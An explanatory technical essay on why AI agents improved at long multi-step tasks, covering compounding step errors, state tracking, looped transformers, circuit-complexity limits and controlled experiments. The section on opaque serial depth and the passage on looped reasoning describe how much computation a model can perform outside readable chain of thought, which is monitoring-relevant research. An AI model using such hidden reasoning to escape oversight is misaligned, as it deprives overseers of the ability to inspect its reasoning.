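# Why AI systems got better at long multi-step tasks: planning, state tracking or new architecture

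## The question, the terms and what each explanation predicts

A long-horizon task is one that needs many dependent steps, so an early mistake can spoil later ones. Examples include finding a fault in a large program and working through a simulated computer network to reach a protected file. AI systems based on large language models used to abandon such tasks or get them wrong, but they now finish many of them. Researchers have not settled why. The systems may plan better or keep a better record of what has already happened. Some may have a new internal design, in which the same layers of the network run several times before the model produces a word. It is also possible that each step became slightly more reliable, and that over hundreds of steps this is enough to explain the improvement.

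### The model and the software around it

A language model reads and writes tokens, which *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines as the basic units of text, usually words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token so far, mixes in information from earlier tokens and sends an updated list to the layer above. Each pass through the stack produces one new token, which the model adds to the text before the next pass. The architecture is the fixed design of this network, including how many layers it has, how they connect and whether any repeat. It is separate from the model's size, the training that sets its internal numbers and the software around it.

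In an ordinary transformer, every pass has the same number of layers, so a hard question gets no more computation per token than an easy one. Developers usually address this with a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes as text before it answers or acts. They train models to do this well largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may give one score at the end of a long attempt or a score at every step. Reinforcement learning can change how a model plans without changing its architecture, which is one reason the rival explanations are hard to separate.

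A model's context is the text it works from on a given pass, and the context window is the hard limit on that text's length. Windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 and then to a million, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). But reasoning gets worse as the context fills up, an effect known as context rot, and *Context Compaction Theory* describes the usable window as often much smaller than the official one.

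On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls and no way to act. The harness turns it into an agent. This is the software that calls the model, runs the tools it selects, feeds the results back and determines when to stop. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common formula, agent = model + harness. (Some engineers reserve "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the running loop. Here "harness" covers both.) Two products with the same model can behave very differently because their harnesses differ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model together.

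*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, assigns the horizon to the task, context length to the model, and long-term memory to the whole system. These three properties can vary independently. A harness can let a model complete a very long task with a short context window by summarising as it goes, at some risk of losing an important detail. A model with a very large window may still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. So a bigger window does not by itself explain why agents now finish longer tasks, though it may well have helped. The survey lists as an open problem how much of the ability to do long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

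### Planning, execution and state tracking

Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order. Execution is carrying out steps that have already been decided. Both definitions follow *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), whose running example is an agent that books a flight. State tracking is keeping a correct record of the situation after each step.

Take a version of the flight example with actual prices. A traveller wants the cheapest of five flights and holds a voucher for 20% off one airline. Flight A costs 200 euros. Flight B costs 230, or 184 with the voucher, and it is the right answer. An agent can get this wrong in three unrelated ways:

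- **Planning fails.** The agent throws out everything except the lowest listed fare and only then looks at the voucher. It reads every price correctly, but it did things in the wrong order, and B was gone before the discount could count.
- **Execution fails.** The agent applies the voucher at the right moment and gets the sum wrong, arriving at 204 for flight B.
- **State tracking fails.** The agent works out 184 correctly, goes on to flights C, D and E, and by the time it chooses, its note of the best price so far still reads "A, 200".

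In all three cases the traveller ends up on flight A, so a test that scores only the booking cannot distinguish them. Most tests of agents score only something like the booking. The record can also differ from the facts, because an agent may finish by saying that the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic uses this example to explain why graders should check outcomes.

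Researchers do not agree on the boundaries between these terms. Sinha and colleagues count state tracking as part of execution, because each step in their scheme fetches a piece of information and combines it with the running state. Their own results give a reason to separate the two, since the models they tested in 2025 were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers, but did worse when they had to keep a running total. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) treats planning and state tracking as separate skills. It uses oracle interventions, which give an agent perfect information of one kind to measure how much its performance improves. The planning oracle describes a next subtask on a best route to the goal, and the state oracle describes the exact current state, such as the agent's square on a grid.

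Even when they are defined separately, planning and state tracking can substitute for each other. An agent whose plan includes "write down the best price after every flight" may never lose track of the best price. An observer would see better state tracking, even though the improvement was in planning.

### Three loops that can take more computation

Giving a model "more time to think" can mean three different things, depending on what repeats.

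The innermost loop repeats layers. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the same block of layers runs several times before the model outputs a token. Running a block of ten layers four times performs forty layers of sequential computation but requires storing parameters for only ten. The model carries its full list of internal numbers from one round to the next, and nobody can read those numbers as text.

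The next kind of repetition is across tokens. Writing a 500-token chain of thought takes 500 passes through the stack, each building on the text so far. This can carry a calculation much further than one pass can, but the only thing that gets from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next is the token the model wrote. The tokens also form a written record that people can inspect and the model can consult later.

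The outermost loop repeats actions. The harness runs a command or clicks a button, the environment responds, and the response is added to the context. Of the three loops, only this one can bring in new information from outside the model. For example, the model can't determine whether a password works until the harness tries it, no matter how many times the model runs its layers.

All three add serial depth, the longest chain of computations that must happen one after another, and to some degree they substitute for one another. Reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeats its layers have made the architecture explanation a current question. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, September 2026) covered those reports and the worry of some safety researchers that such models reason where nobody can read it. OpenAI's chief scientist answered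 that the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. In a short note, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the most plausible reading of the reports, that a model that makes more internal passes may need fewer written reasoning tokens. Raschka adds that making a model larger would have the same effect. A drop in written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model loops its layers, and even weaker evidence that looping made it good at long tasks.

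### The plain alternative and the compounding formula

Three of the four explanations involve a specific change. The planning explanation is that newer agents choose better steps and put them in a better order. The state-tracking explanation is that they keep an accurate record of the task's state for longer. The architecture explanation is that the network can do more sequential computation in each forward pass, and that some earlier failures came from a lack of it.

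The fourth account is that the error rate per step fell roughly evenly across all types of step, and that this alone explains the improvement on long tasks. Anthropic gives a similar example in which an agent repeats a whole task. If the agent passes 75% of the time, it passes three runs in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. The success rates of steps within a task multiply in the same way, and a long task has far more than three steps.

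Let *p* be the step accuracy, the share of single steps that are correct. If every step must be right, the chance of getting through two steps is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting through *H* steps is *p* to the power *H*. To find how long a task can be before success drops to some chosen rate *s*, set the two equal and solve for *H*:

*p*^*H* = *s*

*H* · ln(*p*) = ln(*s*)

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

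Sinha and colleagues call *H* the horizon length and, like most of the field, set *s* at 0.5. The formula then gives a horizon of 69 steps for a model with *p* = 0.99 and 693 steps for one with *p* = 0.999. On a single-step test, the second model scores less than one percentage point higher, a difference many people would attribute to noise. On a 300-step task, the first model succeeds about 5% of the time and the second about 74%.

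When *p* is close to 1, the formula simplifies to roughly 0.693 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. For the horizon to keep doubling, the error rate must keep halving, and a chart of step accuracy over the same period would flatten out just below 100%. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to be running out while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially, which is the illusion in the title of the paper by Sinha and colleagues. So growth in models' time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate) does not on its own show that any new ability has appeared.

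The derivation assumes that errors are independent, with the same *p* at every step, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Neither assumption holds exactly, and Sinha and colleagues themselves measured step accuracy falling as tasks went on. The real horizon is shorter than the formula gives if one error makes the next more likely, and longer if the agent notices errors and undoes them.

Independence matters because an average step accuracy doesn't show how errors are distributed across tasks. Suppose an agent has a step accuracy of exactly 1 on half of all tasks and 0.98 on the other half. Its average is 0.99, so the formula predicts a 50% success rate at 69 steps. The agent actually succeeds on about 62% of tasks at that length, and its success rate never falls below 50% however long the tasks become, because it always completes the error-free half.

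Still, the formula can be used to test the plain account. Researchers can measure how often the older and newer agents get single steps right when given each step alone with the correct state, then use the formula to calculate how much the horizon should have grown. If the newer agent's real horizon has grown by about that much, nothing further needs explaining. If it has grown by much more, then something that exists only between steps has improved, such as how the agent records the state or how often it catches errors.

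### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an older and a newer agent attempt the same long tasks and the newer one does better. We can then change one condition for both agents and see what happens to the newer one's lead.

| Explanation | Plan supplied | State supplied | Written reasoning switched off | Number of internal loops changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better planning | Lead shrinks sharply | Lead mostly stays | Lead shrinks if the agent works out its plan in writing | Little effect on the lead |
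| Better state tracking | Lead mostly stays | Lead shrinks sharply | Lead shrinks if the record is in the written text | Little effect, unless the loops do the tracking |
| New architecture (looped layers) | Depends on what the loops are used for | Depends on what the loops are used for | Lead stays or grows | Lead falls with fewer loops, most of all on long chains of dependent steps |
| Every step slightly more reliable | Lead narrows a little | Lead narrows a little | Both agents get worse; long tasks still follow from single-step accuracy | Any effect shows up in single-step accuracy, and long tasks follow from it |

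The interventions on plan and state come from Rakhsha and colleagues. If the newer agent already succeeds 95% of the time, a supplied plan can hardly help it, while the older agent has plenty of room to gain, so the newer agent's lead would shrink whichever explanation is true. Rakhsha and colleagues met this problem when they compared small models with large ones. They gave the larger models longer tasks until all sizes succeeded about equally often (roughly 30% of the time in two of their game worlds and 75% in the third), and only then compared how much each kind of help added. Under that design, an agent that plans well should gain little from a supplied plan even when its tasks are hard enough to leave room for improvement. A second weakness is harder to correct, because the help arrives as text in the context and an agent that ignores or misreads it will appear not to need it.

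Switching off written reasoning severely tests any ordinary transformer because it removes almost all of the token loop. In 2025 experiments by Sinha and colleagues, large models that had to answer at once could not reliably chain more than six simple lookups and additions in one turn, whereas DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 chained over 100. If a newer model kept most of its lead without written reasoning, the extra computation would have to be happening inside the forward pass. Looping and extra layers are both ways to do this, so the test separates hidden computation from written computation but can't show whether a model is looped.

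Changing the number of loops, as in the table, alters the architecture directly, but the result is informative about long tasks only if fewer loops leave short tasks mostly intact and ruin those with a long chain of dependent steps. A model trained with four loops may break down on all tasks at two simply because it has never had to work that way, which would not show that long tasks in particular depend on the loops. Outsiders cannot run this test on a closed model because they cannot change its loop count.

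### Why a new release cannot decide the matter

Comparing a new model with its predecessor does not show what caused an improvement, because several things may have changed at once. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, found GPT-6 Astra ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6, in practically every category. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built around logic puzzles and generalisation, Astra scored 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra reportedly has a looped design, which may explain the gains. But Raschka also cites press reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for reinforcement learning, which fits a large effort to train models on operating ordinary software. That training alone could improve performance on long computer tasks with no change to the network.

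Architecture, training data, training method, size and harness can all change between one release and the next. With just two versions of each, there are 32 possible combinations, but the public sees only two of them, the old system and the new one. Comparing their scores gives a single number, and any of the five changes could explain it, alone or with others.

Testing models in the same harness only partly solves the problem of comparing them. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, does this in some of its tests, using a minimal harness. Raschka notes that developers usually train a model with one main harness in mind and design that harness around the model's strengths, so a shared harness may understate what the model can do. Testing each model in its own harness avoids this handicap, but then a difference in results could come from either the model or the harness.

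A fault in the test harness can create an apparent gain. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a case from Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, in which a newer model scored clearly better at database queries. The model had started limiting how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. This is one anecdote on a company blog, but the mechanism is ordinary, and nobody would have spotted it from the scores.

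The explanations do not exclude each other, a difficulty that better testing would not remove. For example, a looped model might track state more accurately because it can apply an update several times before it has to produce any output. The new architecture would then have improved state tracking, so both explanations would be correct. Step accuracy would also rise, and someone looking only at the statistics could fairly report that every step had become more reliable.

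The gains from separate improvements also need not add up to the gain from making them together. Suppose a step succeeds only if the agent chooses the right action (probability 0.99), has the right record of the state (0.99) and carries out the action correctly (0.999), all independently. The formula gives a horizon of about 33 steps. Perfect planning alone would raise it to 63, as would perfect state tracking alone, but both together would raise it to 693. Either improvement alone adds 30 steps and both together add 660, so there is no single right way to say what percentage of the 660 is due to planning, even in this toy example, where every number is known.

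## Theory: what a fixed number of layers can and cannot track

Part of the architecture explanation can be examined without running any model. If some earlier failures came from too little sequential computation, there should be tasks that a model with a fixed number of layers cannot do, however well it is trained. Such tasks exist if a widely held mathematical conjecture is true, and the standard example is a form of state tracking.

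### Following five cups

Put cups A, B, C, D and E in positions 1 to 5, with a ball under A. Swap the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 2 and 4:

ABCDE → CBADE → CBEDA → CDEBA

The ball ends up in position 5. Now make the same three swaps in the opposite order:

ABCDE → ADCBE → ADEBC → EDABC

This time the ball is in position 3. The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurred isn't enough. A light switch is easier to track because its state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and a network can count all the flips at once.

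Each swap is a permutation, a rule for rearranging the five positions. There are 120 permutations in all, and doing two in a row gives one of the same 120. Finding where the cups end up means combining a sequence of permutations into one. Mathematicians call this the word problem for the group S5, where the "word" is the sequence. Many experiments instead use A5, the 60 permutations that an even number of swaps can produce.

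The problem also arises in more ordinary settings than a shell game. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the examples of people trading coins in a story and Python code that swaps the values in a list. It also proves that following a chess game is at least as hard if each move lists only its starting and target squares. Conversely, *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that any other tracking task in the same family can be turned into a permutation task with five objects.

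A person following the cups needs one step per swap, but a team of helpers can work in parallel and finish sooner. With eight swaps, one helper combines swaps 1 and 2 into a single permutation while others combine 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and 7 with 8. A second round reduces these four permutations to two, and a third reduces them to one. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of swaps, but it has no upper limit. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if each layer can do only a limited number of rounds, the transformer can't track the cups through a long enough sequence.

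### The conjecture behind the limit

To make this precise, theorists compare a forward pass with a circuit of logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length. Each gate may read any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote. In the class NC1, each gate reads only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, like the number of rounds the helpers needed.

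Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it. Two results connect the classes to the cups:

- A TC0 circuit can reproduce one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers, if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length.
- The five-cup problem is NC1-complete, as the mathematician David Barrington proved in 1989. If a TC0 circuit could solve it, the two classes would be the same.

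So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through sequences of every length without writing anything down. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC0. Constant-depth circuits can track four cups or fewer because the permutations have a simpler structure.

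The theorem leaves two gaps. It allows a transformer to succeed on every sequence up to some length, and it allows one to succeed on most longer sequences while failing on a few awkward ones. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, addressed the gap about awkward sequences. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on random inputs. For long sequences from A5 the ceiling is about 1 in 60, the same as blind guessing. (This also depends on the conjecture, since an unconditional proof would settle it.)

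They then trained small transformers to give the running product of a sequence of permutations without a chain of thought. On inputs of up to 128 permutations, the models could track only a limited number, but the limit rose with more layers, from about 8 permutations with two layers to about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

### What a chain of thought adds

A model can avoid this limit by writing out the row of cups after every swap. Each forward pass then only has to read the last row and apply one swap, which takes a fixed amount of work no matter how many swaps came before.

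How much this helps depends on the length of the chain relative to the length of the input, *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what each length makes possible:

- **A chain that grows with log *n*** adds little. Later work showed that the model stays inside TC0, so it still cannot follow the cups.
- **A chain that grows in proportion to *n*** is enough for the cups, and for any other task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do while reading its input once.
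- **A chain that grows as a polynomial in *n*** lets transformers solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The proofs of what a chain of thought makes possible use a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention spreads evenly over the highest-scoring tokens and each layer can normalise a selected part of its input. The proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them.

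In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers trained to write the running product after every permutation scored 100% at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain of products with filler, accuracy fell to chance, between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models that wrote only every second product, or fewer, also stayed at chance, so the model needs the full record for this task.

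### What loops add

A looped transformer can use the helpers' shortcut inside a single forward pass. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a model that, for an input of *n* symbols, runs a block of eight layers log₂ *n* times, rounded up, and then runs nine final layers. The same parameters work for inputs of any length. A sequence of 1,000 symbols needs ten rounds, so the model runs 89 layers but stores only 17.

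If every layer can have its own parameters, the number of layers needed drops to 4 × log₂ *n* + 5, again with the logarithm rounded up, or 45 layers for the same sequence. By this formula, an ordinary transformer with 32 layers could handle 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers could handle about 262,000. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it leaves out the rounding.) Eighty layers is an ordinary depth for a large model, so in principle such a model could track a state through a sequence longer than most agents will ever process, without writing out intermediate steps.

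Trained models behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers of 6 to 24 layers on A5 and recorded the longest sequence that the best model of each depth could follow with 95% accuracy. Adding about five layers doubled that length. Doubling the width helped far less, adding only about seven symbols.

Tracking the cups takes far fewer loops than written tokens. Ten loops can replace a thousand written rows, because each loop updates the model's internal numbers at every position at once, whereas each pass of a written chain adds one token. But if another standard conjecture is true, a number of loops that grows with log *n* is not enough for the hardest problems in P, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. A long enough written chain can solve those problems.

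The number of loops also has to grow with the input. In the theory, a model that always runs four loops counts as a deeper transformer with a fixed number of layers, so it remains in TC0. It may still track longer sequences than it could with one loop. Training experiments can test whether looped models learn to do so.

### Which recurrent models can follow the cups

A recurrent network reads its input in order and carries a memory from each token to the next. A classical recurrent network can track the cups with a single layer, but it has to process the tokens one after another, which makes training on long texts slow.

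State-space models and other linear recurrent networks were built to avoid this. They update their memory by a linear rule:

new memory = *A* × old memory + *b*

Here *A* is a matrix and *b* is what the current token adds. A computer can multiply the matrices in pairs, just as the helpers combined swaps, so it doesn't have to go through the tokens one by one. The matrices the design allows determine what the model can track.

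| Design | What an update can do | Can follow five cups at any length |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | Apply the same matrix at every token | No, if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| Mamba | Rescale each memory cell separately | No, if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| DeltaNet, standard range | Blend memory cells | No, at fixed numerical precision |
| DeltaNet, extended range | Swap memory cells | Yes |
| RWKV-7 | Mix memory cells in a more general way | Yes |
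| Permutation-diagonal | Move contents between cells, then rescale them | Yes |
| Classical recurrent network | Apply a nonlinear function to the whole memory | Yes, but hard to parallelise |

The results for S4 and Mamba come from "The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" by Merrill and colleagues. Both models have a memory, but it doesn't let them do more on this problem than a fixed stack of attention layers can.

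The two DeltaNet rows differ only in how large the number *β* can be. DeltaNet uses the matrix *A* = *I* − *βkk*ᵀ, where *I* leaves the memory unchanged, *k* is a direction that depends on the current token and *β* sets the strength of the update. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with two memory cells and *k* = (1, −1)/√2. If *β* is 1, both cells end up holding the average of the two values, and the original values can't be recovered. If *β* is 2, the cells swap values exactly. Standard versions keep *β* below 1. The Olmo Hybrid model lets it approach 2, but the released models Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 do not. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that, at fixed precision, models without this extended range cannot track even the light switch. Knowing that a model is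 recurrent is therefore not enough to tell whether it can track state.

Greater tracking power can make a model harder to run in parallel. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that linear designs such as DeltaNet can be run in parallel nearly as well as transformers. A classical recurrent network can solve harder problems, but it probably needs 16 to 20 times as many sequential steps on inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens.

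Recurrent models are also limited by their fixed-size memory, which makes them poor at looking up one item in a long text. Attention does this well. Many real tasks need both state tracking and lookup. For example, a program may shuffle five variables and then use one of them to pick an entry from a long list, so a model has to track the variables and find the entry. The Olmo Hybrid paper by Merrill and colleagues proves that a hybrid of attention and DeltaNet layers can do this for any length, while neither kind of layer can do it alone (for transformers, this again assumes the conjecture). In the paper's small-scale tests, the hybrid stayed accurate as the task grew, while both pure designs got worse.

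A model that can represent a solution may still fail to learn it. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) tested linear recurrent models on sequences of 512 permutations after training them on sequences of 128. All of them did poorly on S5, even with the extended range. *The Automaton Underneath* (Howe, 2026) traces such failures to the added term *b*. Without that term, the same architecture learned the exact rule and had a median accuracy of 100% at 16 times the training length. If this result holds more widely, the obstacle was how the models learned, since the architecture could already represent the solution.

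### Opaque serial depth

Safety researchers have measured depth for a different reason, to find out how much reasoning a model could do without leaving a readable trace. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computations that does not pass through something people can interpret. In an ordinary language model, the interpretable points are the tokens.

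They count depth in simple operations. Multiplying two numbers adds 1 to the depth, and so does applying a simple function to one number. Summing a list adds the base-2 logarithm of its length, because the numbers can be added in pairs. A neuron that multiplies four inputs by four weights, sums the results and applies a simple function therefore has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Formally, a function's depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes it. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds.

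For Google's small open model Gemma 3 1B, the bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the context. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens, the bound is 4,490. A long chain of thought does not multiply this figure, because the count restarts at every token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user of the measure decide what counts as interpretable. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has proposed a stricter version, which treats an output as interpretable only if its meaning comes from the model's original training on human-understandable material. A chain of thought that has become garbled still qualifies, but a new vocabulary invented for reasoning does not. Under this version, text notes, text summaries of a full context and text messages between agents add no depth.

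Redwood's worked count for Gemma 3 1B shows what looping would do. The model has 22 layers that look back over at most 512 tokens, with a depth of 73 each, and 4 layers that look over the whole context, with a depth of 79 each. Producing the output token adds 32:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

Suppose a developer ran all 26 layers four times before each token. Each round passes numbers, not text, to the next, so the count continues through all four rounds. The layers' share rises from 1,922 to 7,688, and the total becomes 7,720.

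Redwood's figure for the ordinary model is less than half the 4,490 found by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, mainly because Redwood allows each gate to do more work. Depth figures are therefore comparable only when they use the same counting method. In the original paper's general formula, the depth of recurrent layers grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but Redwood counts much less depth for Mamba and DeltaNet because a computer can evaluate their linear updates in parallel.

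A high depth count does not always mean more reasoning. About 12,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from a repeated normalisation routine that handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in the measure.

Redwood also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A huge increase in depth per token is therefore an unlikely explanation for Astra's results. A smaller increase could still help, since doubling an ordinary transformer from 32 to 64 layers raises the guaranteed length in the construction above from 64 symbols to 16,384. A model's performance with its written reasoning switched off is better evidence than its depth.

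### How much of this applies to agents

An agent working through a 500-step task writes text at every action, so its layers only have to track what has changed since the last reliable record. The number of serial steps across the whole task has no fixed limit, and a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can in principle simulate any computer program. None of these theorems rules out an ordinary transformer completing a long-horizon task.

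Tools also help an agent track state. It can write a short program to follow the cups, or list the directory if it has lost track of which files it renamed. It needs its own record only for things it cannot look up again, such as which approaches it has already ruled out.

Current models also fail far below the theoretical limits. He and colleagues gave open-weight Qwen3 models a word-problem version of A5, in which an object goes through a series of rotations. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. The models did equally badly on two other problems of the same size that constant-depth circuits can solve. Lack of depth can hardly be the reason, because much smaller four-layer transformers had learned to track about 30 permutations. The Qwen3 models had probably never learned to do this calculation from a written description without a chain of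 thought.

Even with its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right only 62% of the time with four rotations and 29% with eight. In theory, a written record is enough to get every answer right. The remaining errors come from how the model used its record, and better training could reduce them without changing the architecture.

Depth matters more when a model has to work something out before it writes anything. For example, it may have to give the final value of a variable immediately after reading several hundred lines of code that keep changing it, or choose an action whose merits depend on many later moves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a standard form of planning under uncertainty that shallow circuits probably cannot solve. A number of loops that grows only with log *n* would probably not be enough either, but a sufficiently long written plan could be.

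Writing out a thousand updates takes at least a thousand tokens, and the model can make a mistake in any of them. A looped model might do some of these updates internally and so make fewer copying errors, even on tasks that an ordinary transformer can already do.

Architecture is therefore a plausible explanation for gains in tracking state without writing it down, especially if the gains grow with the number of dependent updates. It is a much weaker explanation when an agent can write the state down or look it up.

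## Controlled tests: giving the model the plan or the state

Qwen3 models lost track after a few rotations even when they had a full written record, so something other than depth was causing the failure. Researchers look for the cause with small artificial tasks in which they do part of the work for the model. If the model still fails when given a correct plan, bad planning was not the reason, and failure with a correct record of the state likewise rules out state tracking. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 used this approach, and each points to a different main bottleneck.

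### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total that starts at zero. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The words serve as the plan because they tell the model what to look up next.

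In the main experiment, the model got one word per turn and had to reply with the new total and nothing else. The researchers ran 100 sequences on open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 family (4 to 27 billion). All but the smallest model in each family got nearly every first step right. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its sequences.

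A small, constant error rate cannot produce that result. Under the compounding formula, success falls below 50% within 15 turns only if accuracy per turn averages about 95.5% or less, so a model that starts out near-perfect must get worse as it goes. The researchers measured this decline directly.

Lack of depth is a poor explanation too. Each reply puts the latest total into the context, so the next pass needs only one lookup and one addition, however many turns came before. Neither operation gave the models trouble on its own. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, they did better than on the full task but still got slowly worse over the turns. They seem to have trouble keeping the total up to date, and more trouble when they also have to look things up.

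Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, although the smaller ones could already do a single step. One possible reason is that a large network contains several circuits for the same operation, whose errors average out. Sinha and colleagues imitated this averaging by sampling many answers from Gemma 3 12B and taking a majority vote, but it helped very little.

Roughly a tenth of answers broke the required format, and the researchers counted these as errors. Qwen3-8B did worse because it often wrote out the whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where only the total was allowed, in effect using the answer to work out the total.

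### What planted errors do

As the conversation goes on, the text gets longer and fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured how often the model answered turn 100 correctly.

Their scoring counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total is wrong. Suppose the true total so far is 57, but the history has 67 and the next number is −10. An answer of 57 is counted as correct because 67 − 10 = 57, although the true new total is 47. A planted error therefore doesn't lower accuracy by itself, so any drop comes from new mistakes.

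Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with an error-free history, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. They suspect that it comes from training on next-token prediction, which teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, even if the text is a series of wrong sums.

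Increasing model size solved the problem of length but not the problem of earlier errors. Three open models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they got worse as more errors were planted in it.

Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning when thinking mode was on and they wrote a chain of thought before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The same models, with the same architecture, did self-condition with thinking off. Gemma 3 models that wrote a chain of thought only because the prompt asked for one also continued to self-condition.

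That contrast suggests that reinforcement learning matters, because it rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. But the software also deletes Qwen3's reasoning after each turn, so the model starts each turn afresh, and its reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Non-thinking models also improved when they could see only the last few turns, so part of the benefit may come from what the context leaves out. *LEAD* (2026), which also puts the solution strategy in the prompt, found that isolating each reasoning step mattered more than shortening the context.

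Telling the model to check its earlier totals worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first, then ran out of context because the checking used so many tokens. Qwen3's thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

A later experiment shows that a wrong record can also persist when the model makes no new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records with thinking off. For each record, the model had to write its number in the sequence, add two integers and report whether the same record had appeared before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps.

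Serval then replaced one of the model's own past numbers with one that was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. Each of those steps would be correct under the running-sum scoring, because the model added one every time. So an agent can carry out every step correctly and still have a false record of the task. With a correct reminder before each new message, the model recovered within two steps in all 20 runs.

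### How far a model gets in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and searched for the largest number they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Models that had to answer immediately managed very few. Models that could reason first got much further:

| Model | Steps completed in one turn | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
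| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the compounding formula at 80% success, which assumes independent errors. GPT-5 completed five times as many steps as Claude 4 Sonnet, yet the formula puts their step accuracies at 99.99% and 99.95%. This is what the plain account predicts. But the test looks only at the final total, so it can't tell whether GPT-5 made fewer slips or caught more of them while reasoning. The lengths are also rough, because cost limited the researchers to between 20 and 50 sequences per frontier model. (Qwen3-Next, a hybrid with recurrent layers, beat larger attention-only models, a clue that architecture may matter too.)

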